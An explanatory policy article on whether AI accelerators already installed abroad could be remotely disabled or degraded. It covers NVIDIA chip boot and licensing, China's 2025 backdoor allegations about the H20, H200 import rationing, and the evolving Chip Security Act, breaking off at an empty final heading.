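# Can Installed AI Chips Be Disabled or Degraded from Abroad?

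## What an AI chip needs in order to run, and how it could stop

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips made to draw video-game images. They run in data centres, in groups of eight in one server to more than 100,000 for the largest AI models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain concentrated in a handful of companies, with NVIDIA designing the chips and TSMC, in Taiwan, making them. NVIDIA is American, so a buyer abroad depends on a US company and on the US government's permission to export.

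That dependence is obvious before delivery but harder to see afterward, and buyers tend to confuse three different dangers. Someone might be able to switch the chips off remotely. The chips might need a renewed permission to keep working. Or they might become less useful over some years, once the maker stops supporting them. The evidence for each danger is different, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a chip starts and what it depends on.

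### Why buyers stockpile, and what renting changes

US export controls on AI chips require a seller to obtain a government licence before it ships chips above a certain performance to certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces them. The Biden administration introduced the controls in October 2022, and they have changed repeatedly since. In 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip that NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market, and then reversed the decision. The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers that have US headquarters.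 A licence rule does not physically affect chips that are already installed, so a buyer who expects tighter rules has a reason to buy early and buy extra. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek built competitive models partly on chips from before the ban, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by the Washington think tank CSIS, though smuggled hardware also played a part. The value of such a stock depends on how long it stays usable after a cutoff, meaning a decision by the supplier or its government to end sales, updates, licences and support.

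A foreign cloud company can cut off a customer's access to rented chips without any special feature in the chips. The customer sends its work over the internet to chips in someone else's building, and the provider can close the account whenever it likes or whenever its government orders it to. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported that Chinese companies had been using advanced chips remotely despite the restrictions on buying them. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule targets this practice by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Whether anyone abroad could stop a chip is an open question only when the buyer owns the chip and keeps it in a building it controls.

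### From power-on to useful work

The H100 is a data-centre chip from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which also includes the H20. When an H100 powers on, a small security processor inside the chip runs the first code, which the factory fixed permanently in read-only memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a guide for programmers working on an open-source driver for NVIDIA chips, describes this processor as independent of the host computer, the server that the chip plugs into. The processor finishes its own start-up before the driver loads.

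Firmware is the low-level code that runs on the chip or its board and starts and manages the chip. Some of it is stored in a memory chip on the board. On the Ampere generation, which preceded Hopper, the board's firmware sets the memory timings, turns on the power supplies in order, configures the clocks and manages heat, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Device Initialization (devinit)*. Most of the GPU is unusable until this startup sequence finishes.

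The chip next needs its driver, the host software that the operating system requires to use the accelerator. On a Hopper chip, the driver waits until the security processor is ready, then sends it a single message containing the location of the next piece of firmware in the host's memory, a digital fingerprint of that firmware, a public key and a cryptographic signature. The security processor checks the signature and, if it is valid, starts the new firmware, which verifies and loads the larger program that manages the GPU from then on.

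Signed firmware is firmware that a chip will load only if it carries the maker's signature. The maker creates the signature with a private key that it never shares, and checking it takes only the matching public key and some arithmetic. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, the hardware itself checks the most trusted firmware. The documented check involves no server and no date, so an owner who keeps a copy of the files can still start the chip with them years later. But the owner cannot write replacement firmware or fix a fault in the existing firmware, because the chip would reject the result.

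NVIDIA ships the firmware for the chip's management processor with the driver, and the installer puts the firmware files in a folder on the host's disk, according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*.

Once the driver is running, the chip can take on work. On NVIDIA chips, that work nearly always goes through CUDA, the company's programming platform, which includes libraries of ready-made routines and the tools that turn a programmer's code into instructions for the GPU. NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* compares the driver to "the operating system of the GPU" and lists the CUDA toolkit as a separate product on top of it. Compiled code is specific to a generation of chip, so a binary compiled for one major hardware version will not load on the next. Programs can also carry an intermediate form of their code, which the driver translates on the host for the installed chip when the program starts. A set of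 driver, toolkit and model software that works together today will therefore keep working if nobody changes it. Problems arise when the owner wants to run something new that requires a newer driver.

A large model needs more than one chip. In an H100 server, four switch chips connect eight GPUs through NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. A server program called Fabric Manager monitors the links and lets the GPUs use their memory as one pool. By default, it sends its internal messages to an address inside the server, according to its manual (NVIDIA, 2025). Other network equipment connects the servers into a cluster. O'Gara and colleagues call fast communication between accelerators a key requirement for training the most advanced systems, so damaged links could make a cluster much less useful for training even if every chip still ran.

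### Where the maker comes in

None of the steps above, as the documentation describes them, requires contact with NVIDIA. In an ordinary data centre, NVIDIA is involved at two other points: when staff install or update software and, for certain products, when that software needs a licence.

Updates normally come over the internet. NVIDIA's own complete servers, the DGX line, download most of their updates from the company's machines. The GPU Operator, a tool that installs drivers across a cluster, also needs internet access by default, according to NVIDIA, to download packaged software and parts of the operating system. Both can be set up to work without a connection. NVIDIA's *Installing on “Air-Gapped” Systems* gives instructions for sites that are deliberately kept physically separate from other networks. Staff copy the software collections onto a connected machine, carry the copies to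 the site, and configure the isolated servers to use them. Packaged applications can be carried on a USB stick. A stockpiler would have to make the copies before the cutoff.

The exception is NVIDIA's vGPU software, which lets virtual machines share a physical GPU. A system that uses it must obtain a licence when it starts, either from a server that NVIDIA hosts or from one in the customer's own building. But the customer must first download the local server's licence file from NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's licensing guide, the file is valid for three years under the current policy. A data centre that runs its models directly on whole GPUs, without vGPU, does not need this licence.

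The kernel guides describe what the host has to do to start the chip, and they are good evidence that the start-up needs no outside contact. They do not list everything the code inside the security processor can do, so they cannot rule out an undisclosed function.

### Five ways an installed chip could stop or weaken

| What happens | Who must act | Connection to the outside | Time to take effect |
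|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden kill switch | Whoever controls the trigger | Needed, unless a built-in timer sets it off | Seconds |
| Harmful or restrictive update | The maker issues it; the owner installs it or allows automatic installation | Only for delivery, and a USB stick would serve | Seconds once the new code loads |
| Operating licence lapses | Nobody; the issuer just stops renewing | Only to bring in renewals, possibly as a file | Seconds at expiry, after a wait of minutes to years |
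| Withdrawal of drivers, patches and support | The supplier, by stopping | None | Months to years |
| Physical failure without spare parts | The supplier, by withholding parts | None | Seconds for one chip, years for a large stock |

A kill switch is a function that lets someone other than the owner stop a device remotely. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that its owner has not agreed to. People often use the terms interchangeably, but a backdoor might only leak data, and a seller could disclose a kill switch in the contract. Buyers are alarmed by hidden kill switches, which were among the concerns Chinese regulators raised with NVIDIA in 2025 about its H20 chip. NVIDIA replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches and never should. A remote trigger would also need a path to the chip. The chips have no network connection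 of their own, as CSIS points out, and many data centres sit behind firewalls or air gaps, so a signal would have to travel through the owner's network and the host machine. A timer set at the factory would need no signal, but it would go off whether or not the seller's and buyer's countries were in dispute.

Even without a secret function in the chip, the maker could publish a driver or firmware update that slowed the chip, blocked certain work or damaged something. The update would pass the check at start-up because it had the maker's valid signature. The same check blocks forgeries by anyone who lacks the private key. Owners have some control over updates that they would not have over a hidden switch, because old software keeps running until somebody replaces it. The risk is mostly to owners who install updates automatically, and to those who need a security fix and must accept whatever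 else comes with it.

Unlike a chip with a kill switch, which runs until someone intervenes, a chip that needs an operating licence stops unless someone renews it, so an air gap offers no protection. O'Gara and colleagues discuss this as "offline licensing", a design for future chips that would perform operations only while they held a cryptographic permission. They do not present it as a feature of chips already on sale, and the documented start-up of a Hopper chip contains no such step. NVIDIA's vGPU software gives some idea of what a lapsed licence could do. According to NVIDIA, a virtual machine without a licence starts at full capability and first loses performance 20 minutes after start-up. NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference* lists the complete disabling of CUDA among the eventual restrictions, which would effectively stop AI work. The restrictions lift when the virtual machine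 obtains a licence.

An owner who loses support keeps the chips and software already in place. NVIDIA publishes data-centre drivers in numbered series called branches. An ordinary production branch receives bug fixes and security updates for up to one year, and a long-term branch for three, according to NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle*. These periods are a rough guide to how long an owner could continue after a cutoff before falling behind normal maintenance. A driver still loads after its branch ends, but security holes go unrepaired and a growing list of new software will not run with it. A well-isolated data centre that keeps running the same models might see little effect for a long time, while one that serves the public or wants each new model as it appears would be affected much sooner.

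Hardware also breaks, whether or not governments are in dispute. When a GPU reports a serious error, the jobs on it usually abort. NVIDIA lists a hardware problem as one possible cause, along with faults in its own software and in the user's program. Staff reset the GPU, then restart the server if that fails. If the part itself has failed, neither step helps, and the owner has to order a replacement. An owner who has no supplier can use spares bought in advance, buy on the grey market, or strip parts from other servers, which keeps some servers running but uses up the others.

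## China's 2025 allegations about the H20, and Nvidia's reply

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain possible backdoors in the H20. Its public notice specifically mentioned remote shutdown. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any such function. Chinese officials then advised companies against buying the H20, and a year later they were still rationing the more powerful H200. The dispute has produced very little evidence about the H20 itself.

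### The chip at the centre of the dispute

The H20 is a less powerful version of the H100 that NVIDIA built to comply with US export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025. According to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*, NVIDIA wrote off $4.5 billion of unsold stock and put its lost sales for the quarter at another $2.5 billion. The administration lifted the block in July. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told CNBC that the aim was to keep China "addicted" to American technology.

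Many Chinese commentators did not see this as a favour. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a newsletter article on Chinese technology policy, describes a surge of scepticism after Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly belittled the H20. They had also argued that selling it would hold back Huawei, which designs competing AI chips in China.

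On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security wrote on its WeChat account that foreign chips, devices or software might contain backdoors that let a manufacturer control them by sending special signals. Its examples were cameras and microphones that turn themselves on, which have little to do with data-centre processors. Later that week the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification on advanced AI chips to keep them out of "countries of concern". Chinese regulators therefore had public evidence that the US government wanted to know where exported chips were.

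### What the CAC wrote

The CAC's short notice began by asserting that serious security problems in NVIDIA's computing chips had recently come to light. It did not describe a problem or name anyone who had found one. It then said, correctly, that US lawmakers had called for tracking and positioning functions in exported chips. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, although the bill had not advanced since, as Tang (2025) noted in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*.

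In the next sentence, which made the headlines, the CAC said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technologies for "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" were already mature. The English translations differ in an important detail. Geopolitechs refers to mature technologies "for computing chips", which could mean techniques that are ready to build in. *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025), from the German technology site heise online, refers to mature technology "in" the chips, which sounds more like something already there. Neither version includes a test, a method or an expert's name. The H20 appears only at the end of the notice, where the CAC told NVIDIA to explain the risks of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s it sold in China and to submit supporting documents.

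The CAC cited three laws as its authority, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Geopolitechs identifies the article in each that lets officials summon a company when they discover significant security risks, a lower bar than proving a defect. Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty, and the likely fines were at most 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000), which is trivial for a company of NVIDIA's size. A formal cybersecurity review was the larger threat, because operators of critical infrastructure, mostly government agencies and state-owned companies, can no longer buy a product that fails one. The CAC did not open a review of NVIDIA that day or use the term "cybersecurity review".

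Read literally, the notice records a suspicion and a demand for documents. Its only factual claim about remote shutdown relies on supposed revelations by unnamed Americans.

### Who might have called the technology mature

The CAC named nobody, so the only way to trace the claim is to look for Americans who had recently said something similar. The closest match is Foster's interview in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (Reuters, 5 May 2025). Foster is a Democratic congressman from Illinois who designed several computer chips during his earlier career as a particle physicist. He told Reuters that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

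This closely matches what the notice said about tracking. The method Foster had in mind would time a signal between the chip and a secured server to work out the farthest the chip could be from that server. Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the method would show roughly which country a chip was in. Google already tracked the chips in its own data centres, according to two of Reuters' sources, but nobody had put the technology into broad use.

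The allegation about shutdown is a poor match for what Foster told Reuters. He wanted regulators to write a second rule, requiring that chips not boot unless they were properly licensed under export controls. Reuters described this as more technologically complex than location verification. Foster was still asking chip makers, "How would you actually implement this?", which he would probably not have asked about a mature technology. He did not tell Reuters that the H20 or any other chip on sale could do it.

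Foster's second rule would also have created an operating licence, not a remote off switch. If the CAC was relying on Foster, it applied his confidence about tracking to his proposal about booting, and described the result as remote shutdown. The CAC may have had another source in mind. American researchers such as O'Gara and colleagues had also been writing about on-chip controls, but for future chips. The editors at heise online could not work out which experts the CAC meant, and knew of no confirmation that a mature version of the technology existed.

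The case for pressing Nvidia on tracking was stronger. The company had said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them, while Foster and the experts Reuters consulted said the means to do so largely existed. These positions are compatible if Nvidia meant only that it did not track its products, but a foreign regulator could still reasonably ask whether that was what it meant.

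### NVIDIA's denial

On the day of the summons, an Nvidia spokesperson said that the company's chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". On 5 August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a longer post denying that the chips contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

Reber directed the post at "pundits and policymakers" who wanted to require kill switches, and added that some people suspected such switches might already exist. He did not mention China or the CAC. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* judged that he was writing for American lawmakers at least as much as for Chinese regulators. This seems right, because most of the post argues against building a kill switch and only a few lines deny that one exists.

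His main argument was that any built-in way to disable a chip is a weakness that hackers could find and use. He cited as a precedent the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed and the Clinton administration introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted its users' messages, and the government held copies of the keys so that its agencies could read those messages. In 1994 a researcher showed that users could keep the encryption and shut the government out, because the chip enforced government access with a code of only 16 bits, short enough to guess by trying every possibility. Few companies adopted the chip, and the government dropped the project in 1996.

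Reber also distinguished a GPU kill switch from the "find my phone" and remote-wipe functions that people accept on their smartphones. The phone's owner, he said, chooses and controls those functions. NVIDIA offers optional software of this kind for diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reports and security patches, "with the user's knowledge and consent". Reber compared a hardwired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

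The denial is some evidence against a kill switch, because it is categorical and public, and a company that sells chips worldwide would suffer badly if someone then found one. But NVIDIA would have had the same commercial reason to deny a switch that existed, especially if a government had ordered it to keep the switch secret. The post contains no design documents, test results or outside audit. Reber cited independent validation as a principle of good security but did not point to any validation of the H20.

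The denial rules out a hidden switch, but not the withdrawal of support or a harmful or restrictive update, which would arrive through the patching that Reber defended. Nvidia might also be unable to keep his promise that its chips will never have kill switches, since Congress could pass a law requiring them.

### The case in Chinese state media

The day after the summons, a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" demanded "convincing security proofs" from the company, as Reuters reported in *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. News outlets worldwide attributed it to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, pointed out that the newspaper never printed it. Meng Fanzhe, a young commentary editor, had posted it on one of the paper's WeChat accounts, with a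 chatty video version. The group's director, David Bandurski, argued that a printed commentary would have carried the leadership's authority, but this kind of post was meant to spread online and make Nvidia uncomfortable. The post is therefore weak evidence of what senior officials believed about the chip.

On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published an article saying the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe. According to the wire report reproduced in SemiWiki's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*, the article claimed that a hardware backdoor could give Nvidia's chips functions including remote shutdown. Tech Edition's *Nvidia's H20 chip faces growing distrust in China amid alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the article cited an American surveillance initiative from 1992 and the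 tracking bill of May 2025 as support.

Chinese commentators supplied more of the technical argument. The technology columnist Wang Xinxi, quoted in Asia Times, wrote that all NVIDIA's computing chips contain private areas where data is encrypted, and that this makes a backdoor technically possible. Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, had warned that someone could plant malicious code while a chip was being made, packaged or tested, and that buyers would struggle to find it. Others pointed to NVIDIA's management software, which can read each chip's unique serial number and might help locate the chip.

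Together, these points make a better case than any one of the articles did. The owner of an H20 cannot read or replace much of the code that controls it. The maker has to obey American law, and American lawmakers were openly asking for ways to control exported chips. There is also a precedent for secret cooperation between a US technology company and an intelligence agency. CPO Magazine reports that RSA, an American security company, accepted a $10 million contract to include in its products a component that the NSA wanted and could exploit. This precedent is more troubling than the Clipper Chip, which Reber chose, because the government announced that chip and customers could avoid it, while RSA's customers did not know what they were buying. On this view, NVIDIA should have to prove that its chips are safe, not just deny the allegations.

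This argument justifies caution, but it doesn't establish that the H20 has a kill switch, because it shows only opportunities and no evidence that anyone took them. Chip makers encrypt code to protect trade secrets and prevent tampering, so even a chip with no backdoor would have encrypted areas. The management software runs on the owner's server and could reveal a location to someone abroad only if information left the building.

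Security specialists outside China had little to examine. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier posted the accusation on his blog, in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), without saying whether he believed it. One of his readers quoted Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who was "skeptical" because the announcement had so little detail. Other readers asked how a shutdown command would reach a GPU inside a server. One suggested a chip that would stop working unless it kept receiving a signal, but admitted that this would be very easy to notice because the chip would fail in every isolated data centre. Blog comments are not expert testimony, but the question of how a command would reach the chip is a real one, and it remains unanswered even if backdoors are possible in general. Another reader proposed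 grinding down sample chips layer by layer to look for extra circuits, though an inspection might miss a well-hidden one.

The CAC does not appear to have published a finding or a test result, or to have cleared the H20, in the sixteen months since the summons. It moved faster in 2023, when it opened a formal review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on 31 March and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. If the CAC had found a working kill switch in the H20, it would have had a powerful reason to say so, both to warn Chinese owners and to embarrass the US government. Its silence suggests that it did not find one, though officials might have kept a discovery secret to avoid revealing how they made it. The silence is much weaker evidence that no switch exists, because nobody outside the CAC knows how hard it looked.

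### From discouraging the H20 to rationing the H200

Chinese officials acted against the H20 without waiting for a public finding. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that, over several weeks, authorities had sent companies notices discouraging its use. The advice was strongest for government and national security work, by state enterprises and private companies alike. Around the same time, NVIDIA agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, which did not ease suspicions there.

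On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20 and delivers roughly six times the performance. Within two days, Ma's *Security woes may loom over H200 in China* (2025), published in the state-run *China Daily*, warned that cybersecurity worries could hold down demand.

The US terms gave new grounds for those worries. Finished H200s had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains the detour as a way to collect a 25% tariff. US law does not allow the government to charge a fee on exports directly, so the chips had to enter the country first. Reuters reported in May 2026 that the arrangement had caused unease in the Chinese government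 about tampering or hidden vulnerabilities, though its sources described the detour mainly as a legal workaround. No evidence has emerged that anyone altered a chip on the way. Still, the US government had added a stop where people in the United States could handle every licensed chip before delivery, only months after Chinese commentators warned about implants in the supply chain.

Chinese policy then changed several times. In January 2026, customs authorities told their agents that H200s were not permitted to enter the country, and officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* quotes one person briefed on the instructions, who called them "basically a ban for now". The sources could not say why the government had issued them.

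Later the same month, the government gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, though it had not settled the conditions. According to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*, officials had discussed making companies buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with each order. One source called the licences too restrictive and said that customers were not yet placing orders.

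By mid-May the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA had not delivered any. Reuters' sources said the companies had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, partly because of an unexplained change on the American side. They also cited two regulations on supply-chain security from the State Council, China's cabinet, which had set off a government-wide search for foreign dependencies in critical technology.

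The restrictions eased in the summer, which Liu attributed to a shortage of AI chips caused by soaring demand (*China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia H200 Chips*). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s on the mainland, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Tom's Hardware (2026, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). China's planning agency had to approve every purchase, and regulators steered buyers towards keeping most of their allowance in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips.

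About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October but planned no more shipments. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

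### Security fear, bargaining or industrial policy

Chinese officials may have feared a kill switch, wanted leverage over the US government, or wanted to protect Chinese chip makers. They could have had more than one of these motives, but each would lead them to act somewhat differently.

The August 2025 guidance kept the chips away from the most sensitive work first, as one would expect if Chinese officials believed that Americans could turn them off. Officials who believed this should also have trusted the H200 no more than the H20, since a switch in the Hopper design would probably be in both, and the H200 had passed through American hands on the way. But they let some H200s in after a year of discouraging H20s, although nothing public about the chips' security had improved in the meantime. This suggests that fear of a switch was not the only consideration, or even the deciding one. It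 does not refute the security explanation, because an official could decide that 20,000 suspect chips at two internet companies are a tolerable risk and that half a million are not.

The timing of the summons is consistent with a bargaining tactic, since it came two days after US and Chinese officials finished trade talks in Sweden. The CAC cited the American tracking proposals, so it may have hoped to make US lawmakers reconsider them. The news site HotHardware, in *China Allegedly Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports*, suggested that the January 2026 customs order might also have been meant to strengthen China's negotiating position. But a bargaining tactic should ease once the other side makes a concession, and Chinese customs turned away a much better chip within weeks of the US government offering it in December 2025. Perhaps Chinese negotiators wanted a different concession,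 but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against the bargaining explanation.

Protecting domestic industry explains more of the record. If that was the goal, officials would discourage an American chip when Chinese companies could make something comparable, and admit a limited number when they could not. By January 2026 Huawei and others had products that rivalled the H20 but lagged far behind the H200. The proposal to tie H200 purchases to Chinese chips would clearly help Chinese manufacturers but do little to guard against a kill switch. Loosening the limits during a shortage also fits an industrial motive better than a fear of kill switches. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the government wanted to relieve a bottleneck in AI training temporarily while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Lutnick gave the Senate much the same explanation in April 2026,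 as did David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. Both were defending an export policy that had so far produced few exports, so their agreement is weak evidence.

The security and industrial explanations are hard to separate, because a government can fear dependence on foreign chips without believing that they contain a kill switch. The 2025 ban on the H20 and the November 2026 halt, whatever the reason for it, both interrupted supply without requiring any hidden function in the chips. A Chinese official who had seen the first interruption would want domestic alternatives even if they fully believed Reber's denial. The purchasing restrictions, however severe, are therefore poor evidence about what is inside an H20.

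The companies that wanted the chips seem to have worried less than the regulators. By December 2025 they had ordered more than two million H200s, far more than NVIDIA had in stock. When the official route closed, some considered the black market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. Companies willing to buy that way evidently thought the immediate value of the computing power outweighed the risk of a remote shutdown. But they may know no more about the hardware than the regulators do, and a company that expects to replace its chips in a few years can accept a risk that a government planning for a long conflict would not.

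## What the Chip Security Act says about tracking and disabling chips

The Chip Security Act was the main bill on chip tracking when the CAC complained that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in the Senate on 8 May 2025. A week later, eight House members from both parties introduced their own version, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, led the group, which included Foster. The bill is not yet law, but in early December 2026 congressional leaders were about to attach it to the annual defence bill. The first version could have led to mandatory disabling features on exported chips. Later versions dropped that plan but did not forbid the features.

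### How the text changed

The U.S. Senate's original *Chip Security Act* (2025) had two stages. In the first, the commerce secretary would have 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, before anyone exported or re-exported them, or transferred them within a foreign country. Licence holders would have to alert BIS promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it.

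In the second stage, the secretary would have to study within a year which mechanisms to add beyond location tracking. Candidates included "workload verification", or checking what kind of computing a chip is doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of chips that someone had acquired illicitly. If the secretary found a mechanism appropriate, it would become mandatory on exports within another two years. The bill did not define "modify the functionality", but the phrase would cover both slowing a smuggled chip and stopping it altogether.

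Manufacturers can't know which chips will later be smuggled, so a function meant for smuggled chips would have to be built into every chip, including those sold to buyers who had followed the rules. Those buyers would have to trust the US government's view of what counted as illicit. This passage was a better basis for China's worry about remote shutdown than the unnamed experts in the CAC's notice. But it ordered only a study, and any resulting requirement would have applied to future exports, not to H20s already in Chinese data centres.

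House drafters had begun to remove the passage before the CAC summoned Nvidia. The 15 July draft of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) dropped both workload verification and the modification of functionality from the study. It also extended the first deadline to a year and added a clause about kill switches. A late August discussion draft, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), kept these changes. Both drafts listed ways to comply that need no electronics, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. But the secretary would still have had to require any later enhancement that the study identified, and could look for enhancements serving any national security or foreign policy objective.

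On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further rewrite by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The committee changed the main requirement so that a chip would need a mechanism that reliably verified whether someone had illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern", as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). This is a looser test than location verification, because an inspector can satisfy it by counting the chips in a building.

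Huizenga then proposed adding the bill to the House's defence bill. His text of 28 June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is the most detailed guide to what Congress might enact, though its filing does not mean that the House adopted it. Commerce would first study the available mechanisms and report to Congress within 210 days. It would propose rules by day 270 and finish them within a year, requiring only what was consistent with its recommendations. Two years after enactment, it would assess possible enhancements, and it would then have up to two more years to require any it thought appropriate. The amendment uses "may" for the secretary's power to require these enhancements, where the earlier texts used "shall".

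| | May 2025 bill | July and August 2025 drafts | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | 180 days | One year | One year, after a study |
| What Commerce must require | Location verification | Location verification, with audits and company certifications among the options | Verification that nobody has diverted the chip, with similar options |
| Study of ways to modify smuggled chips | Yes | Removed | Not included |
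| Later mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory if Commerce identifies them | Optional for Commerce |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | Commerce need not require them | Commerce need not require them; other enforcement powers stay intact |

The June text does not completely rule out reconsidering disabling functions. The later assessment must cover anti-tampering methods and "any other method" the secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A future secretary could count remote disabling as one of those methods.

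### Why the kill-switch clause is weaker than a ban

The kill-switch clause is a rule of construction, which tells officials and courts how to interpret the rest of a law. Under the June text, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a device work only in permitted places.

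Because the clause uses the word "direct", it rules out only an order to mandate kill switches. It does not forbid the secretary from choosing to mandate them, as a ban would by saying that the secretary may not require such a mechanism. A secretary who refused to mandate kill switches could cite the clause in defence. It would be much less help to a company suing to stop a mandate, because the secretary could reply that the mandate was a choice and that nobody had claimed the section required it.

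The drafts of July and August 2025 and the amendment of June 2026 do not mention due process or prohibit features that could disable functionality without it. CSIS overstates the clause when it describes the draft bill as "prohibiting" such features.

A secretary who wanted disabling functions would still need legal authority to require them. The section might supply it, because it lets the secretary require enhanced mechanisms and defines a mechanism broadly enough to include almost any security feature in software, firmware or hardware. Read literally, the clause does not limit that power, because permitting the secretary to require something is different from directing the secretary to do so. The opposing argument is that Congress would be unlikely to single out kill switches if it meant to leave them available, and that the enhancements are mainly for detecting diversion, which a kill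 switch does not do. A court might well find this argument more persuasive.

A requirement for a disabling function could also come from existing export law. The June text includes an item, absent from the 2025 drafts, saying that nothing in the section directs the secretary to limit the enforcement powers that the secretary and other agencies have under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 or any other law. The wording is clumsy, but its evident purpose is to leave those powers intact. Licensing may not count as "enforcement", but nothing in the bill would curtail it. The US government can already demand a lot of a seller without a new statute. The H200 terms, for example, sent every chip through an American laboratory. If BIS tried to make a disabling function a condition of an export licence, someone might challenge the condition under the 2018 law, but the Chip Security Act would not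 prevent it.

The same clause's wording on mechanisms that would weaken a chip's cybersecurity has become less protective. The 2025 drafts referred to mechanisms that "undermine" cybersecurity, but the June text refers only to those that "meaningfully undermine" it. Congress could therefore be directing Commerce to require a mechanism that makes a chip slightly easier to attack.

The clause has some value for a buyer because, while it stands, nobody can claim that the Act requires Commerce to put kill switches in exported chips. It also covers operating licences, since a chip that stops working when its licence lapses has had its functionality hindered. Foster's plans fit this reading. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require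 licences to operate advanced GPUs. He would have little need for that bill if the Chip Security Act already required such licences.

### What would change for chips already abroad

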